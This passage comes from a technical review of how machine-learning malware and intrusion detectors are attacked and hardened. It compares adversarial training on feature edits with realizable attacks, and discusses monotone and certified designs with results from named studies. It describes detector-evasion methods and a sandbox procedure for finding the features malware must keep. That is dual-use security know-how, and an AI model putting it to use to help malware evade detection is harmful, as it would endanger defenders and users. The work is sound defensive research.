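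Attacks that ignore constraints on the data can produce invalid records. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack put values as high as 247,739 into a field that should hold a category code, while a constrained version of the same attack produced only valid entries. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that this problem is more serious for some detectors than others. Phishing detectors mostly use features of a web address, which an attacker can change directly. In network records, packet counts limit byte counts, so edits that ignore this limit create records that no real traffic could generate.

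A constrained attack also requires the modified list, *x* + δ, to satisfy the rules. FENCE, an attack on botnet detectors, meets this requirement by grouping related features. It changes the most influential feature and recalculates the others in its group to match.

Suppose the attacker can make up to two changes to evade the toy detector. Without constraints, the best edit deletes encryption and adds the common library, for a score of 0. The result is useless as a training example because it looks like any program that uses a library and contacts a new domain. If encryption has to stay, the lowest possible score is 1, and one way to reach it is to add the library and the help files. This constraint makes the training example realistic, since the result is the same disguised malware that the detector originally missed.

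Obeying the rules doesn't guarantee that a matching program exists. In their Windows experiments, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that every feature list produced by MoEvA2, a constrained attack, satisfied their rules, but they had no way to turn the lists back into programs. Constraints can also cancel the time saved by working with lists instead of programs. MoEvA2, which searches by trial and selection without gradients, needed 36 seconds per example, almost as long as AIMED needed to alter and run a real program.

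### PDF malware and the features an attacker has to keep

Tong and colleagues tested the approach on four detectors of malicious PDF files. Two of them, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, record which paths occur in a file's internal structure. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. One version keeps the numerical values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

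The realizable attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects inside a malicious PDF. It uses a sandbox to check that a variant still behaves maliciously and the detector's score to choose which variants to develop further. The researchers hardened each detector by retraining it repeatedly, either on EvadeML's variants or on feature edits, then ran EvadeML against it. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML found no evasive variant. The last column is for a modified version of the feature-space attack.

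| Detector | Original | Trained on EvadeML | Trained on feature edits | Feature edits, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical (content) | 2% | 96% | 100% | not defined |
| PDFRate, binary (content) | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Training the structural detectors on plain feature edits helped, but about a third of the files could still evade them. For the numerical version of PDFRate, this training worked at least as well as training on real attacks. To the researchers' surprise, the binary version resisted EvadeML without any hardening, so it doesn't show whether the training helps.

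Tong and colleagues repaired the structural detectors by adding one condition to the feature-space attack, that it leave every conserved feature unchanged. They call a feature conserved if an attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the malware's function. Fixing eight of SL2013's 6,087 features raised its robustness from 62% to 87%, and fixing seven of Hidost's 961 features raised its robustness from 70% to 100%. With 100 test files, chance may account for part of the gap between 87% and the 96% from training on real attacks, but the improvement over plain feature edits is clear.

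### How to find conserved features

The researchers found the conserved features automatically, using malware that already existed.

1. Take a malicious PDF, delete one object, rebuild the file and run it in a sandbox. If the file still behaves maliciously, the corresponding feature is not conserved. Repeat for every object.
2. For each feature that remains, put an object from a benign PDF in place of the original and run the file again. If it still behaves maliciously, drop that feature too.
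3. Combine the results from many files. Drop a feature if it turned out to be dispensable at least three times as often as it turned out to be essential, along with any features that depend on it.

The remaining features mostly concern embedded scripts and the instructions that run when someone opens the file. A few belong to the page structure and also occur in harmless PDFs.

This procedure requires software that can take PDFs apart and rebuild them, a sandbox that recognizes malicious behavior, and a collection of malware. It involves handling live malware, and some of the files it produces still work as malware, but nobody has to search for a variant that evades a detector or write new malicious code. The skill is closer to that of an analyst who takes a sample apart to see which pieces it needs. A defender would presumably have to repeat the work when attackers adopted a different way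 of exploiting PDFs.

Statistics on the training data can't replace the sandbox for finding conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to pick the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the method had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. Ordinary training data reflects malware authors' habits, including ones they could easily change, such as leaving out the author's name, so it doesn't show which features their malware needs.

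Choosing the features by expert judgment gave mixed results. An expert would probably name the features that involve JavaScript, the scripting language in most of these malicious PDFs. Holding only those features fixed gave SL2013 a robustness of 100%, better than the full automatic list did. Hidost's robustness was 53%, lower than with no features fixed. The expert's list for Hidost lacked three of the seven conserved features. Tong and colleagues say they don't know how much small errors in the list matter, but the Hidost result suggests that they can matter a lot.

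### Other attacks on the same PDF detectors

Tong and colleagues tested the hardened detectors on five real attacks that were not used in training. They found that detectors trained on simplified models of the attacker resisted these attacks better than detectors trained on real attacks.

The difference was largest with MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose benign features to add. Detectors trained on EvadeML caught none of its variants in most cases, while those trained on feature edits that left conserved features unchanged caught all of them. Mimicry+, an attack that makes a malicious PDF resemble particular benign ones, largely evaded the numerical PDFRate trained on EvadeML, but not the one trained on feature edits.

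The researchers also wrote an attack on the conserved features, exploiting a flaw in how a research copy of PDFRate reads files. A detector that used only conserved features caught none of these variants, and the numerical detector trained on EvadeML caught about 30%. Both detectors trained on plain feature edits caught all of them. The binary detector trained with conserved features fixed caught 98%, so fixing those features during training had not made it depend on them alone.

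Hidost and SL2013 did less well against reverse mimicry, which inserts malicious content into a benign file. Hidost trained with conserved features held fixed was still nearly 20 points more robust than a detector that used only those features. But some variants succeeded because they placed scripts in parts of the file that the detectors do not examine, and training on feature lists cannot fix that gap.

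These results are the best evidence for feature-space training, but they have limits. The researchers tested MalGAN on feature lists and did not build the PDFs. Reverse mimicry and the custom attack use no information about the target detector, so they are not adaptive attacks. The amount of training material may also have differed. EvadeML was so slow that the researchers ran it on only 40 malicious files, and they describe this restriction only for EvadeML. A detector trained on a wider range of EvadeML variants might have performed better against the other attacks.

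### Botnet traffic and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked the same question about other detectors and got one clear success and one clear failure. The success was in detecting botnets, networks of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. The team trained neural networks on traffic from three botnets and hardened them with either unconstrained PGD or FENCE, the constrained attack that keeps related features consistent. All of FENCE's examples satisfied the constraints on network traffic, while none of PGD's did.

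The failure occurred with a random forest that detects Windows malware from 24,222 features of a program file. AIMED was the realistic attack, and each hardening method supplied examples made from 1,500 malicious programs. The table gives robust accuracy against AIMED in each case.

| Detector | Realistic attack | No hardening | Trained on PGD | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
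| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

PGD raised the Windows detector's robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. MoEvA2 lowered it slightly, to 75.75% with constraints and 75.35% without them. Raising the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference for any of these attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help in small numbers, they won't help in any number.

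The botnet experiment's 100% scores are weaker evidence than they appear. FENCE is a feature-space attack. Its designers say that its feature lists correspond to feasible traffic, but nobody generated that traffic in this experiment. The result shows that training on unconstrained edits can protect against constrained ones. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious sample above a random benign one, was about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

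To explain why PGD helped in one case and not the other, the researchers compared the examples from each attack. They measured how similar the edits' directions were using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two edits push the features the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. They also defined aggressiveness as the distance an attack moves a sample divided by the distance from the sample to the nearest correctly classified benign one.

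For the botnets, PGD's edits had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 with FENCE's. Both attacks changed the same feature most, a count of bytes sent through one common port. For Windows malware, the similarity between PGD's edits and AIMED's was only 0.39. PGD barely moved the samples, with an average aggressiveness of 0.02 compared with 42.26 for AIMED. AIMED changed many features that record which system functions a program imports, whereas MoEvA2 changed almost nothing except byte statistics.

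Direction probably matters more than distance. FENCE moved the samples of two botnets about four times as far as PGD did, and training on PGD still gave full protection. AIMED's average may also be misleading. The paper lists a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2, which is impossible with an average of 0.02 and so few samples. If that figure belongs to AIMED, a few extreme samples account for most of its average.

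### Android detectors trained on either kind of attack

Bostani and colleagues found a case in which feature edits gave broader protection than realizable attacks. They trained a neural network on 10,000 DREBIN features and hardened it with attacks that could change up to 50 of them. One was PK-Greedy, the white-box attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, which transplants benign code. They then tested the network against PK-Greedy and against EvadeDroid, a realizable black-box attack. These are the gains in robust accuracy over the unhardened network, in percentage points:

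| Trained on | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy (realizable) | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| JSMA (feature edits) | 59.3 | 48.4 |

Training the network on PK-Greedy protected it against that attack but almost no others. Training on JSMA came within a few points of the same protection against PK-Greedy and also helped against EvadeDroid. This agrees with the PDF experiments, where detectors trained on one realizable attack remained vulnerable to others.

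Simplified attacks still took less time to generate after the researchers made the realizable attacks much faster. Modifying apps takes over 200 seconds per example. The researchers cut this to about a second by calculating in advance how each transplant changes the features, much as McFadden and colleagues did for REPLICANT. Training the neural network on PK-Greedy still took around 15 hours for each pass through the data. JSMA and PGD needed at most 0.09 seconds per example.

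Training on feature edits doesn't always give the best protection. With RAMDA, a different set of 379 Android features, training on EvadeDroid protected the neural network and a decision tree well against both realizable attacks. Results for a single setting can also be unstable, so the pattern across many settings is better evidence than any one comparison. For example, the robust accuracy of one decision tree fell from 58.1% to 18.8% when the training budget rose from 50 changed features to 55.

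### Why the studies disagree

The features are part of the explanation. Bostani and colleagues find that hardening works better when a detector has a few hundred features that most programs use than when it has thousands that are mostly zero. In a small space, a search through feature edits covers more of what an attacker could exploit. They trained networks on JSMA with 20 different budgets. Training closed more than half the gap between the original detector's robustness against PK-Greedy and perfect robustness 12 times with DREBIN features and 17 times with RAMDA's. The PDF results fit this pattern, since plain edits worked with 135 features and fell short with 961 and 6,087. But JSMA did well on 10,000 DREBIN features, so the number of features can't fully explain the results.

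The type of model also matters because it affects how the detector can be trained. The botnet detectors were neural networks, so PGD could use their own gradients to attack them throughout training. The Windows detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD against a separate neural network and retrained the forest on the results. The forest was therefore trained on another detector's weaknesses, and its failure may reflect this indirect method as much as any general fault in feature edits. That would also explain why extra examples didn't help the forest, whereas Bostani and colleagues found that they often made neural networks more robust.

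The two feature-space attackers also had different aims. In the Windows experiment, PGD's examples stayed close to the original samples, and a larger budget did not move them further. The attacker in the PDF experiments kept lowering the score as long as the reduction outweighed the penalty for further changes. Tong and colleagues chose this design because real attackers usually try to look as benign as possible. Training on minimal edits may leave a detector unprepared for an attacker who makes far more changes than evasion requires.

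Across these results, training seems to help more when it changes the same features as the real attack. Training with PGD protected the detector against FENCE, which targeted the same byte count, but not against AIMED, which moved the features in different directions from PGD. Bostani and colleagues compared how often each feature changed in training and in attacks, and also found that more overlap went with more robustness. Conserved features work in a related way, by keeping the search away from features that a real attacker must leave unchanged.

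Overlap could also explain the poor results of gradient-based training on the commercial antivirus model and on the Windows image detector described earlier. Li and colleagues conclude from the image detector's results that adversarial training designed for image recognition does not carry over to malware. That conclusion is too broad, because the Android networks did well. However, those networks trained on attacks that change 0s and 1s, not on slight changes to nearly every pixel.

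A defender can measure overlap only with some examples of the real attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest using evasive samples captured from past attacks, or a small number from an existing generator, to guide an attack that takes little compute. The defender would then need some working attacks, but far fewer than it would need to train on them directly. The PDF experiments needed less, since taking existing malware apart was enough to identify the features that the feature-space attacker should leave unchanged.

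### What feature edits do to ordinary detection

Training a detector on feature edits to make it more robust often lowers its performance on unaltered inputs. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes the difficulty of balancing robustness with ordinary accuracy as a key limitation of adversarial training. Bostani and colleagues measured the loss for three types of model. The table gives F1 on unaltered apps.

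| Detector | Original | After PGD | After JSMA | After PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, DREBIN | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Linear model, DREBIN | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Decision tree, DREBIN | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Neural network, RAMDA | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Linear model, RAMDA | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

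The linear model lost 13.5 points on DREBIN features and almost 20 on RAMDA's. Bostani and colleagues suggest that unrealizable examples fall among benign programs, and that a detector trained to flag them also misclassifies the real programs nearby. A linear model has only one weight per feature, so it can't treat such an example as an exception. The neural networks could curve their decision boundary around the examples and lost at most 1.5 points. The researchers advise against training linear models on unrealizable examples.

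Training on PK-Greedy kept F1 nearly intact in every case, but on DREBIN features it gave the linear model and the decision tree little robustness. A training method that hardly changes a detector will preserve its clean performance, so the F1 results are not a strong argument for realizable attacks on their own. The defenses in the two columns on the right of the table are not equally effective.

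For the botnet detectors, by contrast, training on realistic examples reduced clean performance more than training on PGD did. For Virut, ROC AUC fell from 79.96% to 78.75% after training on PGD and to 71.91% after training on the realistic, constrained attack.

A detector can keep a high overall score yet catch less malware at the low false alarm rates it needs. After training on plain feature edits, Hidost still had a ROC AUC above 99%, but it caught noticeably less malware when Tong and colleagues held the false alarm rate below 1%. The competition that *DeepTrust* describes addresses this by testing robustness only for detectors that flag no more than 1% of benign apps.

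Fixing the conserved features recovered much of this loss. SL2013's ROC AUC returned to above 99.9%, with only a slight drop in detection at the lowest false alarm rates. The binary PDFRate improved most at low false alarm rates. Hidost's ROC AUC reached about 99.8%, although the detector trained on EvadeML still caught more malware at very low false alarm rates.

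## Detectors built so that certain changes cannot help

Training on attacks, real or simulated, protects a detector mainly against changes similar to those it trained on. A defender can instead choose a design that makes a whole class of changes useless to the attacker, and this does not require producing any attacks. Even an attacker who knows every weight in the detector cannot evade it with those changes, however well they search.

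### Scores that additions cannot lower

The simplest such design, a monotone (or monotonic) detector, deals with attackers who add harmless content. In a monotone detector, adding a feature to a program never lowers the program's score. If the detector is linear, this means no weight is negative.

The toy detector becomes monotone if the defender sets the weights of the three harmless features to 0. The malware then scores 5 whatever the attacker adds. But the backup program, which the detector used to pass because of the negative weights, now scores 3 and triggers a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 4 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses a simpler piece of malware whose only feature is encryption.

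| Program | Original detector | Monotone, threshold 2 | Monotone, threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware with all three additions | −1, missed | 5, flagged | 5, flagged |
| Malware with encryption only | 3, flagged | 3, flagged | 3, missed |
| Backup program | −1, passes | 3, flagged | 3, passes |

No rule based on these five features could catch every disguise of the simpler malware and still allow the backup program. Once that malware adds the library and the help files, it has the same feature list as the backup program.

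Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, extend the idea to any set of changes. Write *P* ⪯ *P′* if the attacker can turn program *P* into program *P′*, φ for the procedure that extracts features, *f* for the score and τ for the threshold. A detector is robust if, whenever *P* ⪯ *P′*,

*f*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ implies *f*(φ(*P′*)) ≥ τ

An attacker's changes cannot help a program evade detection if they never lower any feature's value and the detector's score never falls when those values rise. Each change then raises the score or leaves it the same, so a program above the detection threshold stays above it.

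Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one working on suitably processed features. This result has limited practical use because the processed feature could simply be the robust detector's own verdict, and the proof gives no method for finding features that a defender doesn't already have.

### What monotonicity costs

Real monotone detectors also raise false alarms like the one in the toy example. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) trained several monotone detectors on a small collection of PDF files. They averaged 99% accuracy with a false alarm rate under 2%, whereas an ordinary neural network had 99.9% accuracy and a false alarm rate of 0.07%. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, a rate of 2% means about 20 false alarms per malicious file, and 0.07% means fewer than one. The design came from an earlier monotone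 detector, which caught only 62% of malware in a time-ordered test on more than 1.1 million program files.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured how much this design reduces detection performance for five kinds of Android detector. They trained each detector on a year of Google Play apps and tested it on apps from 30 later months, when about one app in ten was malware. Every month, the detector also learned from 400 newly labelled apps. The long test and the scarcity of malware keep all the F1 scores low. In the last column, a white-box attacker adds benign code to every malicious app, and the ordinary detector learns from any altered apps among the 400.

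| Type of detector | Ordinary, no attack | Monotone, with or without attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| Max pooling, 10,000 features | 42.9 | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| Max pooling, all features | 48.1 | 38.4 | 36.7 |

None of the five attacks tested, each inserting up to 100 pieces of benign code per app, evaded a monotone detector. That result follows from the mathematics, so the attacks mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

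Robustness did not always make the monotone version the better detector. The monotone neural network scored lower than the ordinary one even when the attacker altered every malicious app. In the last row, the monotone version scored less than 2 points higher under attack but almost 10 points lower when nobody attacked. Its advantage under attack grew to 8 points when the attacker kept adding code until an app was also unlikely to be among the 400. A defender who expects few malware authors to do this might prefer the ordinary version and train it on the attacks that analysts catch, although attackers still evaded it about a quarter of the time.

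### Keeping the strongest evidence

The monotone detector in the last row is MalSets, which Herzog and colleagues designed to reduce the cost. Ordinary linear detectors and neural networks add up the contributions of all features, so benign features can cancel malicious ones. MalSets converts the text of each feature into numbers with a general text encoder, and a small network turns these into 200 values, called channels. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the highest value that any feature produced, which is known as max pooling. If *S* is the set of features in the app, *o* the set that the attacker adds, and *r* the resulting list of channel values, then

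*r*(*S* ∪ *o*) = max(*r*(*S*), *r*(*o*)) ≥ *r*(*S*)

The last step adds up the channels with weights that can't be negative, so the final score can't fall either.

The guarantee needs both max pooling and a constrained last step. With max pooling but an unconstrained last step, the white-box attack still succeeded 96.5% of the time, because added code could raise channels that counted towards a benign verdict. With a constrained last step on an ordinary neural network, the attack succeeded every time, because added code could lower the values before they reached that step.

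MalSets also differs from most Android detectors in using every feature it finds. The usual fixed list of 10,000 features leaves out nearly three quarters of the feature strings in a typical app, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not occur in the training year. Omitting features especially harms a monotone detector, which must score a benign app at least as high as any malware whose features all appear in that app. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 features, 14% when it uses 100,000 and 3% when it uses all of them. In the toy example, the backup program has every feature of the encryption-only malware, but a detector that also recorded component names would probably find a feature in the malware that the backup program lacks.

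### When attackers can lower a feature

A monotone score does not protect against changes that lower the features themselves. EMBER, a standard set of more than 2,000 features for Windows files, includes the proportion of each byte value in a file. An attacker can lower the proportion of one byte value by adding text made of other values, without removing anything.

Gimenez and colleagues ran eight off-the-shelf attacks on 200 malicious files per detector. With EMBER features, monotone boosted trees withstood all eight attacks on 73.5% of the files, compared with 75.0% for ordinary boosted trees. Monotonicity therefore did not improve robustness in this test, and it lowered ROC AUC from 97.5% to 92.7%.

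The researchers then chose 40 features that are hard to lower without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of functions it imports. Unlike the conserved features in the PDF experiments, these can change, as long as they only increase. Monotone detectors using these features withstood every attack, but their ROC AUC was only 76.2% for boosted trees and 69.0% for a neural network. An ordinary random forest with the same features had an ROC AUC of 94.6% and withstood the attacks on 98.5% of the files. The forest has no guarantee of robustness, but Gimenez and colleagues consider it the best compromise among the detectors they compared.

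Their other proposal, ERDALT, learns to build safe features from unsafe ones. Suppose an attacker replaces calls to one system function with calls to an equivalent one. The first function's count falls and the second's rises, but their sum stays the same, so a monotone detector can safely use the sum. The first layer of ERDALT computes weighted sums like this one. Training pushes it towards sums that no known change lowers, and a monotone network then scores them. If the defender knows how every available change affects the features, and none of those changes lowers any of the sums, no combination of changes can lower the score.

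In practice, the defender knows only some of the changes an attacker can make. ERDALT learned them from 1,033 attack samples, and its designers describe it as empirically robust, not certified. It withstood the attacks on 96.0% of the files, with a ROC AUC of 93.0%. The researchers also tried a simpler method, discarding every EMBER feature that any of the same samples had lowered and training an ordinary random forest on the rest. That model withstood all the attacks and had a ROC AUC of 95.2%.

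ERDALT therefore does little to support the view that design can replace attack generation, since it needs attacks to learn from. But it may need less than its experiments used. It learns from the difference between a program's features before and after a change, and its proof assumes that each change has the same set of possible effects on every program. A defender could perhaps measure those effects by altering harmless programs, without producing any evasive malware.

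### Certificates from voting chunks

Other designs protect against any kind of change, but only up to a certain size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) adapts one such design from image recognition.

1. Train a classifier to judge a program from a single chunk of it, for example 512 consecutive bytes picked at random.
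2. Cut each new file into chunks of that size, with no overlap.
3. Classify every chunk separately and count one vote for each.
4. Give the file the verdict that gets more votes.

Suppose 15 of a file's 20 chunks vote malicious and 5 vote benign, a margin of 10, and a tie counts as benign. Each chunk the attacker changes could switch its vote from malicious to benign, which reduces the margin by 2. Changing *D* chunks therefore reduces the margin by at most 2*D*, and the verdict cannot change if the margin exceeds 2*D*. Changing 4 chunks leaves at worst 11 votes against 9, so the file is still flagged. Changing 5 could produce a tie, and the file would pass. Gibert and colleagues count ties as malicious, so under their rule the file would still be flagged after 5 changes, but 6 could let it pass.

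A block of *p* overwritten bytes touches at most ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 1 chunks of *z* bytes. The extra chunk is needed because the block may start partway through a chunk. With 512-byte chunks, the file in the example has 10,240 bytes, and a block of up to 1,536 bytes touches at most 4 chunks wherever it is placed.

Insertions do less damage per chunk. Each new chunk adds a vote but doesn't switch an existing one, so it reduces the margin by 1, and the margin has to exceed only *D*. The file in the example would survive 9 added chunks, which leave at worst 15 votes against 14. However, inserting bytes in the middle of a file shifts everything after them, which changes the contents of every later chunk. Gibert and colleagues therefore pad the header and each section with zeros to a whole number of chunks before dividing the file. An addition between two sections then leaves the chunks of the other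 sections unchanged.

The table shows the certified accuracy of a version that uses the MalConv network and 512-byte chunks. Certified accuracy is the share of files for which the verdict is correct and no change of the stated size can alter it.

| Size of change, relative to the file | Overwriting | Inserting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
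| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |

For insertions, the figure falls to 43.1% when they reach 90% of the file's size and to 0% at 100%. A certificate describes the worst case, so real attacks usually do less well. Gibert and colleagues combined several kinds of insertion into one attack and ran it on 500 malicious files. The ordinary MalConv network caught 33.0% of them, while the chunk-voting version caught 85.2%, of which its certificates had guaranteed 81.6%.

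On unaltered files, chunk voting lowered MalConv's accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.1%. The paper's main results don't include false alarm rates, but we can estimate one. The detector caught 96.8% of the 500 malicious files, and the full dataset was about half benign. If the test set was also about half benign, the detector wrongly flagged between 4% and 5% of benign files. Where one file in 1,000 is malicious, that rate would produce more than 40 false alarms for each malicious file, which is too many for most of the settings described earlier.

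### Certificates from random deletion

Chunk voting works best when the attacker's changes are in one place. In the example, five altered bytes in five different chunks are enough to void the certificate, because they affect as many chunks as an altered block of about 2,000 bytes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies against a limited number of edits anywhere in the file. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one byte, and the edit distance between two files is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other.

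The detector makes many copies of a file, randomly deletes most of the bytes from each copy, classifies what remains of each, and takes a vote. The classifier trains on files cut down in the same way, so it learns to judge a program from a small sample of its bytes. In the researchers' preferred setting, each byte has a 99.5% chance of being deleted.

This design limits the attacker because most copies lose most of the attacker's changes. Suppose the attacker replaces *r* bytes and each byte has a chance *p* of deletion. All *r* replaced bytes vanish from a copy with probability *p*ʳ, and what remains could equally well have come from the original file. Only the other copies can change their vote. If μ is the share of malicious votes for the original file, the share for the altered file is at least

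μ − 1 + *p*ʳ

Huang and colleagues prove this bound for insertions and deletions as well. The verdict holds as long as the bound stays at one half or more, so the certified radius, meaning the largest number of edits covered, is

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log *p*⌋

With *p* = 0.995 and 90% of the votes malicious, the radius is 101 edits. A unanimous vote raises it only to 138. Nobody can compute μ exactly for a real file, so the detector estimates it cautiously from a sample of copies, and the certificate holds only with high probability.

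| Chance of deletion | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 98.9% | none |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

The medians are within a few bytes of the highest values the formula allows, so for most files a better classifier would hardly extend the radius. Deleting more bytes would extend it, but at a deletion rate of 99.9% the detector misclassifies about one file in six. On a second dataset, accuracy had already fallen to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%. Huang and colleagues extended the radius without losing accuracy by requiring less agreement for a malicious verdict than for a benign one. This raised the median radius for malicious verdicts to as much as 582 bytes. They report accuracy but not false alarm rates in these comparisons, so the effect on false alarms is unclear.

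A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in their test. Gibert and colleagues object that current attacks add thousands of bytes, and a version of RS-Del caught only 66.0% of the malware in their combined attack. That comparison may be unfair, because Gibert and colleagues write that they deleted 3% of the bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues never deleted fewer than 90%. If the 3% is not a misprint, the version Gibert and colleagues tested could not have certified a verdict against even one edit.

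### Proofs that do not fit the detector

The detector in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) also takes a vote among randomized copies, but it randomizes a file's EMBER features instead of its bytes. It blanks out some groups of features, adds random noise to a tenth of those that remain, and classifies 50 copies. Its accuracy on unaltered files was 99.81%, slightly above an ordinary detector's 99.75%. The reported precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 0.25%, by far the lowest of the certified designs, although the datasets differ.

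The certificate is much weaker than these figures suggest. Its radius is

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where σ is the noise level, *p* is a cautious estimate of the winning side's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the paper's example, σ is 0.3 and 90 of 100 copies vote malicious, which gives a *p* of 0.78 and a radius of about 0.23. This is a distance between feature lists, and nobody has worked out which changes to a real program stay within it. A feature that counts something changes by at least 1 if it changes at all. Unless the detector rescales its features, one extra imported function could be enough to exceed the radius.

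The guarantee is also doubtful within the radius. The formula comes from a proof in which every feature receives noise, but here most receive none. A decision tree compares a feature with a cutoff, so a tiny change that moves a noiseless feature past the cutoff could switch the votes of many copies at once.

The experiments don't make up for this. The test variants came from a tool that rewrites programs without changing their behavior, and the ordinary detector caught 99.80% of them and the smoothed one 99.86%. A clear gap appeared only after the researchers added random noise to the variants' features, similar to the noise the smoothed detector had trained on. The ordinary detector then caught 94.77%, while the smoothed detector still caught 99.86%.

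Small implementation details can also make a valid proof inapplicable. Gibert and colleagues point out that a version of MalConv with no negative weights, released for an evasion competition, was faulty because its final step, softmax, compares a malicious score with a benign one. Even without negative weights, added content can raise the benign score more than the malicious one.

### Attackers outside the stated limits

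Every certificate applies to a stated class of changes, and a defender needs to know something about attackers to choose the right class. MalSets covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers can also remove or obfuscate features, but leave both out of scope. They argue that additions are the main threat in the research literature, and that removing malicious features without breaking the malware remains an open problem. Renaming may be a more practical way around the guarantee. It removes one string and adds another, so the proof doesn't cover it. MalSets also gets some of its accuracy from strings that the malware's author chooses, such as component names and web addresses.

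The 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues selected depend on a different assumption, that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. This is true of a criminal who rents malware, but not of the malware's author. Gimenez and colleagues respond that the guarantee holds as long as the defender keeps the list of attackers' abilities up to date. To do that, the defender has to keep following what attackers do, but doesn't have to write attacks.

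A more basic problem with limiting the size of changes is that attackers can easily make large ones, an objection Gimenez and colleagues raise against most earlier certificates. Gibert and colleagues concede that attackers can defeat chunk voting by adding benign content equal in size to the original file. They reply that attackers now have to add that much, when a few hundred bytes were enough against earlier detectors. This rules out the smallest and quickest attacks, but a program that grows from half a megabyte to one megabyte doesn't stand out, and copying benign content takes no special skill.

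Huang and colleagues argue that their much smaller radius is still useful. Many attacks make one small edit after another, so requiring more edits slows them down. The radius is also large compared with the number of edits needed to evade YARA, a widely used tool that matches files against written rules. In a sample of malware and benign files, 83% of rule matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could break most of those matches with fewer edits than RS-Del's guarantee covers for many files. This comparison shows that the rules are fragile, but an attacker facing RS-Del can still make more edits than the guarantee covers.

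Their third argument is that RS-Del also helps beyond its certified radius. They ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, and four went well outside the radius. RS-Del still had a lower attack success rate than the ordinary detector for four of the six. For one attack with no known defense, the rate fell by 20 percentage points. This is the most persuasive of the three arguments, but like the case for adversarial training, it rests on experiments with particular attacks and not on the certificate.

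A monotone detector's guarantee holds however much the attacker adds, so the objection about the size of changes does not apply to it. Monotone detectors are the best example of robustness that needs no attacks in training, at least where attackers can in practice only add things. But a defender who never generates attacks may not notice when other changes become practical, because neither the training data nor the proof would reveal a change that the guarantee doesn't cover.

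## Evasion of intrusion detectors on networks and computers

An intrusion detector classifies activity as it happens, either in network traffic or in the events on one computer (a host), whereas a malware detector classifies a finished file. An attacker can't take back a sent packet or erase an event from a well-protected log, but can usually surround an attack with as much ordinary activity as they like.

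Many intrusion detectors are anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it. The best-known evasions work against these detectors by exploiting whatever their models of normal activity leave out. Designers may therefore need to think about how to produce attacks, even though the detectors train without any.

The present evidence on network detectors fits the position that training on edited feature lists is enough. The evidence on host detectors is closer to the position that a correct description of the attacker's possible changes is enough, because most of the successful evasions add normal activity, which a defender can design against.

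### What an attacker can change in traffic

In *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) group the features of network traffic by what limits the attacker.

- Some features come from packets that the victim sends back, so the attacker can't set them.
- Some must stay at zero, because the network drops packets that break the communication protocol.
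- Some must stay within the range of values found in that type of malware's traffic. The researchers assume that the malware would stop working outside it.
- Some depend on each other, like the byte and connection counts described earlier.

Two of these limits are weaker than they look. Malware often communicates with a server that the attacker runs, in which case the attacker also controls the replies. The ranges come from existing malware, so they don't cover everything attackers could do.

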